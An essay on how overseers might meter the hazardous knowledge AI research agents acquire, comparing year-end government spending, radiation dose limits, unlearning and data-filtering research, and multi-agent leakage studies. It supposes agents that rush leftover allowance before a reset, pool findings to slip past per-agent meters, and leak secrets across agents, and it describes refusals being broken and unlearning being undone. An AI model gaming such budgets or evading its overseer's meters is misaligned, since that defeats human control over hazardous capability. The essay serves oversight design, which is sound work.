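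In 2010, the new UK government found that its predecessor had made billions of pounds of commitments that relied on underspending elsewhere or on the Reserve, the Treasury's contingency fund, according to Hansard's *Public Spending Control* (2010). It saw no reason to expect enough underspending to cover them all, and announced that it had cancelled £1.5 billion of them. It also abolished End Year Flexibility. The Welsh Government's *Budget Exchange Mechanism* dates the replacement scheme to 2011–12, and Baumann calls the scheme more restrictive. The Treasury made an exception for Northern Ireland and honoured about £217 million of savings for that year, according to the Northern Ireland Office.

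A department that doubts it can keep unspent money has reason to treat that money as expiring. Korac, Moser and colleagues (2019), in *Tackling year-end spend-downs at the central government level*, found such doubt in Austria, where the rules on carrying money over had changed. Uncertainty about those rules and the risk of losing unspent money seemed to explain the year-end rush to spend. According to a summary by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, Liebman and Mahoney anticipated this problem and argued that Congress should commit to preserving rolled-over money in future budgets, because agencies would otherwise probably refuse to roll money over.

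Newer evidence also supports the precautionary explanation. Eichenauer (2020), in *December Fever in Public Finance*, studied daily records of voluntary contributions by 27 OECD countries to the World Bank from 2002 to 2013. The countries' fiscal years end on different dates, so she could separate the effect of the deadline from that of the season. She concluded that the deadline causes the year-end peaks. She also found that unexpected demands for money reduce spending at the end of the year, which is consistent with officials holding a reserve that an emergency then uses up. The precautionary and procrastination accounts could both be partly right, since one office may save for emergencies while another puts off its paperwork.

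British embassies provide another test, because they all follow the UK fiscal year, which ends in March, while their host governments follow various calendars. *Do governments crowd out governments?* (Baumann and Klymak, 2022) examined 399 overseas offices over ten years. In every country, spending was higher in March than in the average month. Everyday spending in March was about 1.4 standard deviations above January's level, and the rise was about 0.4 standard deviations larger where the host government's year also ended in March. One possible reason for the larger rise is that buyers with the same deadline compete for the same suppliers, who may charge more. Baumann and Klymak had earlier found that firms' margins in Ukrainian procurement auctions were 7.5% higher at the end of the fiscal year.

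### A research agent before a reset

A research agent under a fixed window would have the same reason to save and then rush. Suppose its allowance is 10 units per 30 days, as in the worked example. Its valuable projects usually take 7 units, and it keeps the other 3 in case a surprising result needs follow-up. If nothing has come up by day 29, and minor hazardous questions still earn a little reward, a reward-seeking agent will use the 3 units on questions it has ignored all month.

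Over twelve windows, these leftovers come to 36 of the agent's 120 units. Without them, it would reach the danger threshold of 50 units in the eighth month instead of at the end of the fifth. A government that pays for a poor project in the last week mainly loses money, but the agent's last-minute questions add hazard while producing almost no useful research. Three units of hazard are equally dangerous whether they come from a trivial question or an important one.

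Rollover removes the agent's reason to hurry, but it may do little to reduce the total it uses. Once the agent has saved its reserve of 3 units, it can use each new allowance in full. If it has no better project, it will ask the minor questions anyway and will have used 117 units after a year instead of 120. It will leave much more unused only if it expects better uses later, and it can then save enough for the large bursts described in the worked example.

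The overseer could cap carryover at the 3 units the agent wants as a reserve. The most the agent could take in two days across a reset would then rise only from 20 units to 23. The agent wouldn't have to rebuild its reserve every month, though the cap wouldn't limit the total.

Saved allowance brings a further risk when there are several agents, because they could all spend it at once. The British commitments were affordable only if other departments spent less than they were allowed. An overseer who assumes that most agents will not spend their savings takes a similar risk.

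Shared reset dates could also overload the reviewers, much as shared fiscal years put pressure on suppliers. An overseer with thirty agents could avoid this by resetting one agent's allowance each day. But agents that pool their findings could get around the staggered resets by passing hazardous questions to whichever of them still has allowance.

### Making late spending more expensive

Baumann proposes a charge on departmental spending that rises during the year. In his example, a department with £120 pays nothing extra in the first six months and 20% extra in the last six, so it can buy £120 worth of goods early or £100 worth late. In his simulation of procrastinating departments, based on spending data from Northern Ireland, such a charge raised the value of their spending by more than 10% in every variation of the model. This result depends on procrastination being the cause of the year-end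 surge in spending.

The same charge would do little to reduce hazardous knowledge. If the meter counted 20% extra near a reset, the research agent's 3 leftover units would cover only 2.5 units of findings. But the agent could avoid the charge by using all 10 units early in the month. It would then learn as much as before and be saturated for the rest of the month.

A charge on the agent's reward would work better. The three-project agent in the previous section ignored any charge below 0.7 per unit, but last-minute questions are worth much less than its projects. If they earn 0.1 per unit, a charge of 0.2 makes them not worth asking and still leaves most of the reward from valuable projects. The overseer would need to estimate roughly what such questions earn, which is easier than estimating the value of every project.

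### Officials and agents

The comparison is weakest where officials spend for reasons other than the deadline. Agencies often fear that the legislature will cut next year's budget if they return money this year, so they may spend the remainder even when they have no use for it. An AI agent need not have this incentive, because its overseer can fix all future allowances in advance, whereas a legislature votes on a new budget each year. But an overseer who based each month's allowance on the previous month's use would recreate the incentive.

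Procrastination may not apply to research agents either. An agent has no obvious reason to put off work because it is tedious. But if its reward depended partly on using its allowance, it would have the same reason as the officials to catch up before the period ends.

Oversight also seems to affect year-end spending. Eichenauer found smaller year-end effects in countries with high administrative quality, so we can't use the size of the US rush to predict how strongly a well-supervised agent would react. An agent might not react at all if it didn't know the reset date, or if it hadn't learned in training that unused allowance disappears.

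An agent that did react could use up its allowance much faster than a government department. Officials have to find a supplier and agree a contract before they can spend, which gives auditors some warning. An agent might need only an hour to read several hazardous papers. Banning hazardous work in the last two days of each window wouldn't solve this, because the leftover allowance would in effect expire two days earlier, and the agent would rush before then instead.

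## Radiation limits: a yearly allowance for harm that accumulates

People who work with radiation also have a yearly allowance, but they have no reason to use it up before it lapses. They gain nothing from the exposure, and regulators assume that every dose adds to their lifetime risk of cancer. Radiation limits therefore show how a renewing allowance works when the harm accumulates and nobody wants more exposure.

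The millisievert (mSv) measures radiation dose, weighted by the harm the radiation does to the body. Natural sources give most people a few millisieverts a year. US rules use an older unit, the rem, which equals 10 mSv.

### Why every dose counts

High doses of radiation damage tissue directly, for example by burning the skin. This happens only above a threshold dose, so a limit set below the threshold prevents it. Radiation can also cause cancer, and a higher dose makes the cancer more likely but no more severe. Regulators estimate this risk with the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that even the smallest dose adds some risk and that doubling the dose doubles the added risk.

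The US nuclear regulator, the NRC (Nuclear Regulatory Commission), published a proposed rule in July 2026 that uses this estimate:

added risk of fatal cancer = 0.00005 × total dose in mSv.

A worker who receives 20 mSv a year for ten years accumulates 200 mSv and an added risk of 1%. The formula doesn't account for when the dose was received, so a new yearly allowance removes none of the risk from earlier years.

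Studies of atomic bomb survivors support a proportional relationship between dose and cancer risk down to about 100 mSv. Below that, the effect is too small to detect, because about 20% of Americans die of solid cancers anyway. If 100,000 people each received 10 mSv, the formula would predict 50 extra deaths on top of 20,000, and chance alone typically moves the total by more than 100.

### Does repair cancel old doses?

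Cells repair some of the DNA damage caused by radiation, so a slow dose may do less harm than the same dose all at once. Scientists allow for this by dividing the estimated risk at low doses by a correction factor. The NRC says the right value is uncertain and partly a matter of judgement.

This supports a fixed reduction in the risk assigned to slow exposure, but not a decaying account, which needs the risk from each old dose to keep shrinking. If the factor is 2, a worker's dose of 20 mSv a year counts as 10 mSv a year. After 50 years the total counts as 500 mSv, and the first year contributes as much as the last. Shrinking risk is a reasonable assumption for tissue damage, because the body heals between doses, but a cell that survives with badly repaired DNA can lead to cancer decades later.

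The NRC finds no scientific consensus that cells fully repair the damage from doses up to some yearly threshold. Such a threshold would be a better argument for a renewing allowance, because people could receive that dose every year without harm. NRC staff called a threshold unlikely in 2012, and a 2020 analysis that the NRC cites puts any threshold no higher than 10 mSv. In 2015, petitioners asked the NRC to relax its rules on the grounds that low doses are good for people. The NRC refused in 2021 for lack of compelling evidence.

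### The limits and their arithmetic

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) recommends limiting workers to an average of 20 mSv a year over five years, with no more than 50 mSv in any one year. *Principles of Radiological Protection*, from Japan's Ministry of the Environment, gives the same rule as 100 mSv per five years and 50 mSv in any one year. The US allows workers 50 mSv every year (eCFR, *Occupational dose limits for adults*). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) knew of the stricter international limit when it revised its rules in 1991, but decided not to adopt it for workers, citing its regulatory experience.

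Before that revision, the US rules combined a quarterly limit with a lifetime formula. The ordinary limit was 12.5 mSv per calendar quarter. An employer who had a worker's dose records could allow up to 30 mSv in a quarter, as long as the worker's lifetime total stayed within

50 × (N − 18) mSv,

where N is the worker's age in years. OSHA's *Maximum Permissible Dose Equivalent for Occupational Exposure* reprints the formula from a 1975 report by the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements (NCRP), a US advisory body. The change to a yearly limit took a few years to spread. An NRC memo wanted licensees in the states that run their own radiation programmes to comply by January 1994.

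The NCRP later paired a limit of 50 mSv a year with a lifetime guideline of 10 mSv for each year of age, according to Windows to the Universe's *Radiation Dose Limits (mSv) for the Rest of Us*.

NASA (2023) requires an astronaut's total dose from spaceflight over a whole career to stay below 600 mSv, regardless of age or sex. The older limits recommended in *Radiation protection guidelines for space missions* ranged from 1,000 mSv for a 24-year-old woman to 4,000 mSv for a 55-year-old man.

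The table shows the most each rule permits, excluding special exemptions. The career runs from age 18 to 68, except for NASA's limit, which doesn't depend on age. The last column applies the NRC's formula, which is a rough guide at doses this high and even rougher for radiation in space.

| Rule | Most in one calendar year (mSv) | Most in a career (mSv) | Added risk of fatal cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
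| Older US rule, quarterly limit with age formula | 120 | 2,500 | 12.5% |
| Current US yearly limit | 50 | 2,500 | 12.5% |
| ICRP, five-year average with yearly maximum | 50 | 1,000 | 5% |
| NCRP, yearly limit with lifetime guideline | 50 | 680 | 3.4% |
| NASA, career limit alone | 600 | 600 | 3% |

The older US rule let workers concentrate their doses in some years because unused allowance accumulated without a cap from the age of 18, even for people who had never worked with radiation. Someone who entered the field at 38 had accumulated an allowance of 1,000 mSv and could receive 120 mSv a year for 13 years, a total of 1,560 mSv. The current limit allows 650 mSv over the same 13 years. But the career maximum is the same under both rules, because the older lifetime limit also grew by 50 mSv a year.

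Over a few days, the older quarterly limit was stricter than the yearly one. It allowed a worker to receive 30 mSv at the end of one quarter and 30 mSv at the start of the next, while the yearly limit allows 50 mSv in late December and another 50 mSv in early January.

The ICRP's average has a similar weakness on a longer timescale. The lens of the eye has the same 20 and 50 mSv limits, and ICRP's *Dose limits* describes its five-year periods as "defined periods", which makes them fixed windows. If the periods for the whole body work the same way, a worker can receive 50 mSv in each of the last two years of one period and the first two of the next. The total is 200 mSv in four years, an average of 50 a year instead of the intended 20.

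The NCRP's lifetime guideline stops this kind of accumulation early. Someone who starts at 18 and receives 50 mSv a year exceeds it in the fifth year and can then average only about 10 mSv a year.

### A lifetime total in yearly portions

The NRC says it uses a yearly limit because the risk depends on the lifetime total, which is impractical to measure. It describes yearly limits for cancer risk as "essentially fractionated lifetime totals". Yearly limits work tolerably for people, who retire after 40 or 50 years, but an AI agent has no natural retirement age.

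An overseer already keeps logs, so it may find a lifetime total easier to track than an employer does. The radiation rules also cover missing records. In its replies to comments on its revised rules, the NRC gives the example of a worker who starts a new job on July 1 without records for the first half of the year. The employer assumes a dose of 12.5 mSv for each missing quarter, which leaves 25 mSv of the year's 50. An overseer could likewise assume that an agent used its full allowance during any gap in its logs.

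Changing employers doesn't refill the allowance either. Under the regulation in FindLaw's *Occupational dose limits for adults*, an employer must subtract any dose the worker received elsewhere that year. An agent that moves between laboratories would need a similar rule that subtracts its whole history instead of one year's.

NASA's earlier radiation standard shows one way to set a limit when the risk is uncertain. According to the National Academies' *Space Radiation and Astronaut Health* (2021), it limited an astronaut's career risk of death from radiation-induced cancer to 3%, at a 95% confidence level. Mission planners had to stay within 3% even on a pessimistic estimate, so greater uncertainty about the risk meant a smaller permitted dose.

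### Why workers stay far below the limit

The NRC, citing its compilation of recorded doses, says that US radiation workers rarely come near even a small fraction of their limits. Since 1991, employers have also been allowed to plan special exposures of up to twice the yearly limit, within a separate lifetime cap of five times that limit. The NRC has received no report of anyone using this option. It attributes this to the paperwork, but employers would probably have accepted that if many workers had been close to the ordinary limit.

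Doses are low mainly because employers have a separate duty to keep them "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when they are well within the limit. To comply, an employer must take reasonable measures to track and reduce doses, but it does not have to reach the lowest possible dose.

Whether a protective measure is reasonable can depend on its cost. The NRC values avoiding one person-rem, which is 10 mSv to one person or 1 mSv to each of ten, at $5,200 in 2014 dollars. Shielding that spares twenty workers 2 mSv each avoids 4 person-rem, so it is worth up to $20,800. US nuclear companies generally spend well above this benchmark.

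The NRC's price resembles the charge per unit that made the three-project agent use less than its allowance. The NRC bases it on the harm from a dose, so it doesn't need to know how much an employer gains from each job. An overseer would like to price hazardous knowledge the same way, but nobody has a comparable price per unit. That price would also have to rise as an agent approached the danger threshold, whereas under the linear model every millisievert has the same price.

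These low doses are poor evidence that a research agent would also stay below a renewing limit. Employers have a legal duty to reduce doses, and workers have good reason to want them low, but an agent whose reward grows with its discoveries has an incentive to gain more of the hazardous knowledge that the overseer is trying to limit.

Employers also reduce individual doses by dividing a job among more workers. This keeps each person within the limit, but under the linear model it doesn't reduce the expected number of cancers. Ten workers who receive 10 mSv each have the same combined risk as one who receives 100 mSv. Dividing hazardous research among ten agents would likewise fail to reduce the risk if they shared their notes.

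### The proposal to drop the duty

The United States may soon test how much of this restraint comes from ALARA. An executive order of May 2025 directed the NRC to reconsider both the linear no-threshold model and the ALARA duty based on it. The NRC's proposal would keep the model and the dose limits but remove ALARA from its regulations. The NRC argues that companies now keep reducing tiny doses with no reasonable stopping point.

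In its place, the NRC proposes a "graded approach", with protective measures that apply at set dose levels. Employers would still have to train workers they expect to receive more than 1 mSv a year, and individually monitor those above 5 mSv. Further measures would apply closer to the limit, but employers could skip any that cost more than $5,200 per person-rem avoided.

The proposal also includes a form of rollover, in which a worker could exceed the yearly limit by using allowance left over from the current and previous four years, up to 100 mSv in any one year. Someone with no dose for four years could then receive 100 mSv at the end of the fifth and another 100 at the start of the sixth. The five-year total would still be within 250 mSv, and the employer wouldn't have to look up the worker's lifetime dose, which is required for a special exposure.

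Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists says the change would expose workers and the public to more radiation to save the industry money (quoted in *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation*, The Daily Record, 2026). McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, asks whether doses could rise toward the limits. The NRC expects its remaining standards and the industry's habits to prevent that. It may be right about existing plants, which already have shielding and procedures designed under ALARA. New reactors would be a better test, because their designers could plan from the start for doses nearer the limit.

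Public comments on the rule closed on August 31, 2026, and the NRC plans to publish the final version on February 17, 2027, according to a timeline by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026). The Energy Department has already dropped ALARA from its own rules, the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports.

### A monthly limit with a lifetime total

The most useful design for an overseer is the NCRP's pairing of a short-term limit with a lifetime total, though the total should be fixed instead of growing with age. Suppose the research agent may acquire 10 units of hazardous knowledge per 30 days and 40 units in all, and always takes as much as it is allowed. With only the monthly limit, it reaches the danger threshold of 50 units on day 121. With only the total, it takes all 40 units on day 1. With both, it takes its last 10 units on day 91. A reviewer then has a month to examine each batch,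 and the total stays 10 units below the threshold to leave a margin for mistakes.

The agent is still saturated from day 91 onward, unless something like ALARA gives it a reason to stop earlier.

An overseer should also enforce the total more strictly than radiation regulators enforce the yearly dose limit. The NRC argues that workers can safely exceed that limit for a short time if their long-term dose stays under control, because harm doesn't suddenly begin at the limit. That is reasonable for radiation, since the fifty-first millisievert adds the same small risk as the fiftieth. But unlike doses, findings can combine into something new, as the worked example showed, so the one that takes an agent over its total could be the missing piece of a weapon.

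## Whether hazardous knowledge is forgotten: AI agents and weapons laboratories

A radiation worker's old doses stay in the lifetime total because their risk doesn't go away. Hazardous knowledge would be different if the agent forgot it, because a refill would then restore only the allowance used by findings the agent no longer had. People do forget, and two sociologists have argued that even the makers of nuclear weapons could lose their skills. Whether an AI agent forgets depends on whether it keeps the knowledge in its working context, in stored notes, or in the model's weights.

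### Context, notes and weights

The context is the text the model works from at each step, including its instructions, the conversation so far, the documents it has opened and the results of its experiments. An overseer can clear it by ending the session, and anything that existed only there is then gone. The overseer can confirm this by reading the text the next session starts with and checking mainly for a summary, because some agents condense a long session into a page or two and pass that on to the next one.

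Notes, files and shared memory are meant to outlast a session, which makes them harder to clear. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) tracked confidential facts through groups of AI agents working on business, financial, medical and legal tasks. They monitored seven channels: the final answer, messages between agents, tool inputs, tool results, shared memory, logs, and output files. A hazardous finding could end up in any of these, and the overseer would have to find every copy, including those made by other agents.

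A text search finds exact copies but misses paraphrases. In the study, fixed rules settled about 70% of the checks, and a second language model judged the rest. On 299 expert-labelled examples, this second model caught 30 of 32 disclosures and raised three false alarms. However, the researchers knew exactly which fact they were looking for, such as an account number or a diagnosis. A method for making a toxin could appear as a protocol, a list of failed attempts or a few lines of code, so a search for it would probably miss more.

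It's easier to replace the agent's whole workspace with a copy made before it learned the material. The overseer can check the restored files against that copy without having to recognise the finding. However, the agent loses its harmless work from the same period, and restoring the workspace doesn't remove messages it has sent or files it has uploaded. The overseer still needs the logs for the meter and must keep them where the agent can't read them.

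The weights are the billions of numbers that determine how a model responds to its input. Training sets them, and ordinary use doesn't change them. An agent's discoveries therefore enter its weights only if a developer later trains the model on records of its work. Restoring the earlier weights would then remove those discoveries, and the overseer could check the restored file number by number. Hazardous knowledge from the model's original training is harder to remove, because there is no trained copy without it.

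### Removing knowledge from a trained model

Clearing an agent's notes is less useful if the model's weights already contain most of a method, because the agent can soon work out the rest again.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents the 4,157 Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy questions and a method for lowering a model's score on them. The benchmark cost more than $200,000 to develop. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows.

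The method is a form of unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer has some of its knowledge. Li and colleagues first compared the model's internal activity when told that it was an expert in a hazardous subject with its activity when told that it was a novice. The difference gives a direction, v, that points from expert to novice. They then trained the model to make the following quantity as small as possible:

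‖M_new(h) − (M_old(h) + c·v)‖² + α‖M_new(b) − M_old(b)‖².

Here M_old and M_new are the model's internal activity before and after the change, h is hazardous text, and b is harmless text from Wikipedia. The first term pushes the model's processing of hazardous text towards that of a novice, and the second keeps its processing of harmless text the same. The constant c sets the size of the push, and α sets the weight of the second term.

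The table gives the share of questions that two models answered correctly. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Hazardous biology | Hazardous computer security | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, before | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, after | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Yi-34B, before | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi-34B, after | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

To look for hidden remnants, Li and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read the answers from the model's internal activity, but these did only slightly better than chance. An automated attack got past the original Yi model's refusals in fewer than 50 steps but produced only gibberish from the altered model after 2,500, though they tried this on just two questions. Scores also fell on 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. However, the unlearning also removed knowledge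 of introductory virology and computer security.

A more demanding test is to train the altered model further and see how soon the knowledge returns. If a model has really lost a subject, it should need about as much training as one that never learned it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, cite a series of earlier studies in which a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, undid the existing safeguards. (A step is one small adjustment of the weights.)

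O'Brien and colleagues' own experiments include an even clearer sign that knowledge had survived. They tested circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text. The model's scores on biology questions fell at first, but soon rose again when they trained it on general Wikipedia text. It is unlikely to have learned specialised virology from that text, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. An overseer who had refilled an agent's allowance because of its low test score would have wrongly treated that knowledge as forgotten.

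### Models that never learned it

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep hazardous knowledge out of models from the start by filtering their training data. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on all the data. For the others, a program flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology. The strictest filter dropped every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage, and only about 5% of that stage's documents were dropped. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

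The filtered models scored close to chance when they had to assess each answer without seeing the alternatives. They did somewhat better on ordinary multiple-choice questions, and their general abilities did not visibly decline. O'Brien and colleagues then trained them further on text related to biological threats. The filtered models still resisted this training after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood.

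This is good evidence that absent knowledge is harder to bring back than suppressed knowledge, but the models were small. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half of the biology questions. The questions are also an imperfect measure, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original set, so the researchers used subsets that were harder to guess. They also tried adding false information about dangerous biology to the training data. This gave no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because it contained clues that helped them guess.

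The most important result for a research agent is that filtered models can use information in a document they are given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and asked them with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when they had it. Adding circuit breaking stopped them from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences held up when the researchers both trained the models further and supplied the text.

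A research agent spends most of its time in this open-book condition, since it reads papers and sees the results of its own experiments. Filtering therefore reduces the knowledge the agent starts with and may slow its rediscovery of deleted findings, but it doesn't limit what the agent learns while it works.

Filtering could still make a real refill possible. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep dual-use knowledge in a separate database and open it only to trusted users. An overseer could do the same for an agent built on a filtered model. The agent would borrow hazardous documents for a project, and its time with them would count against the budget. When the project ended, the overseer would withdraw the documents, clear the agent's context and restore its workspace. This would come much closer to meeting the conditions for a justified refill than the start of a new month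 does. It would work best for knowledge that comes from the database, because the agent could soon repeat an easy discovery of its own.

### What agents give away over time

Two studies from 2026 measure how information builds up when agents work for many steps. Both measure what agents leak, not what hazardous knowledge they learn, so they offer some evidence about timing and combination but none about how fast a research agent would approach the danger threshold.

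Ogundoyin and Ikram ran 970 sequences of up to 20 turns, each with one secret to track. In 311 of them, the secret was disclosed at some point through one group of channels, which covered final answers, messages, logs and files. The last column of the table is calculated from their counts.

| Turns | First disclosures | Average chance per turn, if the secret was not yet out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 2.0% |
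| 2–3 | 188 | 9.9% |
| 4–5 | 16 | 1.0% |
| 6–10 | 19 | 0.5% |
| 11–20 | 69 | 0.9% |

About 60% of the first disclosures came between turns 1 and 3. Ogundoyin and Ikram conclude that later turns add little and find no evidence of sustained accumulation. That fairly describes where most disclosures happened, but the last ten turns still produced 22% of them, and the chance per turn didn't keep falling after turn 5. If it stayed at about 1%, half of the remaining secrets would be disclosed over the next 70 turns or so.

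The script may also partly explain the timing. Each later turn followed one of several patterns, such as handing over a task or asking for a justification. Agents disclosed the secret in 26% of the turns that probed for confirmation, but in less than 3% of the turns of each other kind. An agent that faced these probes later might well have disclosed the secret later.

Early disclosure in this study is no reason to expect a research agent's learning to slow down after the start. The agent in the study held its secret from the beginning and could reveal it for the first time only once, whereas a research agent can keep finding new things.

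*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) examined what several disclosures reveal together. Most of its 1,001 tasks required an agent to alternate between a company's private documents and the web. An observer, itself a language model, saw only the agent's web searches. In one example, the agent searches twice for information about the growth in a shop's online traffic in 2020. It finds the answer, 15%, in a private document and uses that figure in a third search on another subject. No single search states that the shop's traffic grew by 15%, but an observer who sees all three can guess it.

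With a small model, Qwen3-4B, the observer recovered at least part of a private fact in 34.0% of tasks. Gurung and colleagues then trained the model in two ways:

| Training | Tasks fully solved | Tasks with a leak | Web searches per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7% | 34.0% | 3.8 |
| For success alone | 59.3% | 51.8% | 7.4 |
| For success and privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% | 5.1 |

Training for success alone made the agent search more and leak more. The privacy training added a penalty, which used a classifier's estimate P of the probability that a set of searches leaked something. For a new batch of searches, one part of the penalty was

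max(0, P(with the new batch) − max(P(without it), 0.5)).

If the earlier searches had a leak probability of 0.6 and the new batch raised it to 0.9, the penalty was 0.3, even if the new batch looked harmless alone. A separate term penalised batches that leaked by themselves, and the agent received the larger of the two penalties. The worked example used the same before-and-after difference for findings that become dangerous together. It's encouraging that a rough version works in training, but the classifier could check against known private facts, which an overseer of new discoveries wouldn't have.

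The training penalty compared each batch of searches only with those for the current sub-question and the one before. The final test counted all searches within a task, but Gurung and colleagues didn't test an observer who combined searches across tasks. They used documents from only three companies and trained models of at most 7 billion parameters. A different judge, Claude Opus 4.7, found more leaks on a sample of 100 tasks but the same ranking, with leakage of 14.3% after privacy training and 75.7% after training for success alone.

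In *MosaicLeaks*, the observer is the one that learns, and its success shows that a language model can assemble facts from pieces that look harmless. A research agent is better placed to do this than the observer because it sees complete documents and results and can choose what to look up next.

### Separate allowances and shared findings

An overseer with several agents might give each its own allowance. In the worked example, one agent with 4 units per 30 days held 48 units at the end of the year, just below the danger threshold of 50. If ten such agents share their notes, together they hold 40 units on day 1 and 80 on day 31. Each can therefore pass the threshold a month after starting, even though its own account shows only 4 units for that month.

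Separate meters also miss dangerous combinations, much like a meter that resets every month. If each of the ten agents collects 10 different pieces of knowledge, the ten meters together check only 450 of the group's 4,950 pairs and miss 91%.

AI agents can spread a secret in the course of their work, without a plot or an attack. Ogundoyin and Ikram ran the same scenarios with different arrangements of agents, under normal operation and with no one trying to extract the secret. The basic arrangement had two agents. When the researchers added more agents, none of which had permission to receive the secret, it reached at least one of them in 35% of scenarios with a central coordinator and six workers, and in 50% with a seven-agent hierarchy. The overall share of scenarios with a leak hardly changed, so a monitor that only counted leaks would have missed how much further the secret spread.

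They also built a filter that checks who will receive each piece of information and changes it if the recipient lacks permission. The filter let through 94% of permitted disclosures and cut the share of unauthorised disclosures that got through from 96.7% to about 29%. In 95.5% of the leaks that remained, it had failed to recognise the secret. An overseer could use such a filter between research agents, but a leak rate of about 29% is far too high if one missing piece could complete a weapon.

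Ogundoyin and Ikram checked 172,949 pairs of agents' views in which neither agent had the secret, and found none that revealed it when combined. This appears to support separate allowances, but the secrets were single facts, such as account numbers, which can't be worked out from two unrelated conversations. The result may not apply to a hazardous method, because different agents can discover parts of it. Earlier work by Patil and colleagues, which Ogundoyin and Ikram cite, found that an adversary could combine harmless answers from several agents to infer facts none of them had stated.

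The overseer therefore needs one meter for each group of agents that can share findings. The meter would count each finding once, when the first agent learned it, and compare it with everything the group already had. Smaller limits for each agent could stop any one agent from using the group's whole allowance.

Separate meters make sense only if the agents are isolated, and isolation is easy to overestimate. In 2026, AI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged messages. Apple could defend its daily privacy budget by saying it didn't link one day's records to the next, but an overseer can rely on a similar claim about agents only after checking their messages and any shared files, tools and logs.

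### The unwritten skill of weapons designers

The strongest argument that dangerous knowledge can disappear concerns human experts. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that designing nuclear weapons depends partly on tacit knowledge, which people can't fully put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. Explicit knowledge, such as an equation or a drawing, survives in libraries and computer files, but tacit knowledge passes from person to person through practice. If design work stopped and the last designers died without training successors, they say, nuclear weapons would in an important but qualified sense have been uninvented, and a later generation would have to go through something like the original invention again.

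Some of their evidence comes from the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. Physicists there expected designing the bomb to be the easy part, once they had the material for it. Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join because the task would be too simple. The laboratory grew to several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

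A second body of evidence comes from interviews with nearly fifty current and former members of US weapons laboratories. According to a longer account in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, designers used computer programs of up to a million lines but relied on experienced colleagues to judge which results to believe. One designer said that the programs explained 95% of the physical phenomena at best and sometimes only 50%. A newcomer with a suitable background in physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer had tried to write a classified textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic".

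One interviewee put the number of good designers in the United States at about fifty in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Designers' judgement also mattered in production. At one laboratory, they assessed 150 to 200 reports a month for each weapon system, on matters such as whether a scratched part was still good enough.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also described how the weapons spread in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* It recounts that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the first bomb in June 1945. Even with Stalin's full support, Soviet scientists took four years to copy the bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer to copy the design than the original project had taken, even though several British scientists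 had worked on that project.

### How much was really lost?

The copying times are less conclusive than they look. The Soviet Union had to produce plutonium in a country ruined by war, so the four years reflect limited industrial capacity as well as missing skill. MacKenzie also admits that some of the designers' statements came from a campaign against a ban on nuclear testing, and people who want to keep testing have a reason to say that nothing can replace experience. Most of the interviewees had worked on highly refined weapons that leave little room for error, whereas simpler designs tolerate more.

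He and Spinardi also concede that anyone who starts again knows that the task is possible and roughly how hard it is, and that useful skills survive in civilian nuclear power and other military work. They can't rule out that somebody willing to take short cuts could build a crude device reasonably quickly.

A US experiment seems to support that last concession. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how a weapons laboratory recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to find out whether they could produce a credible design using only unclassified material. As the title indicates, they did. This weakens the claim that design needs years of apprenticeship, though designing a weapon on paper doesn't test the skills needed to build one.

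Weapons laboratories have also worked hard to avoid forgetting. In 2005, Linton Brooks, who headed the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, said that the laboratories' remaining staff who had taken a weapon from concept to deployment "could all be carried in one bus", according to Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing*. But the laboratories had responded to the end of explosive testing with powerful computers and experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?* credits these facilities with helping to train a new generation. Senior managers said that confidence in the weapons still rested on expert judgement. Gusterson (2005) describes scientists trying to make sense of decades-old test data from filing cabinets, which suggests that a written record can outlast the ability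 to use it easily.

Later writers on disarmament treat the loss of skill as useful but incomplete. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* quotes a paper by Ford, who thinks that relearning weapons design after a long absence can be terribly hard, even if, as Jonathan Schell argued, the knowledge can't be erased. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, counts the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a weapons complex, which also includes materials, institutions and the meanings people attach to the weapons.

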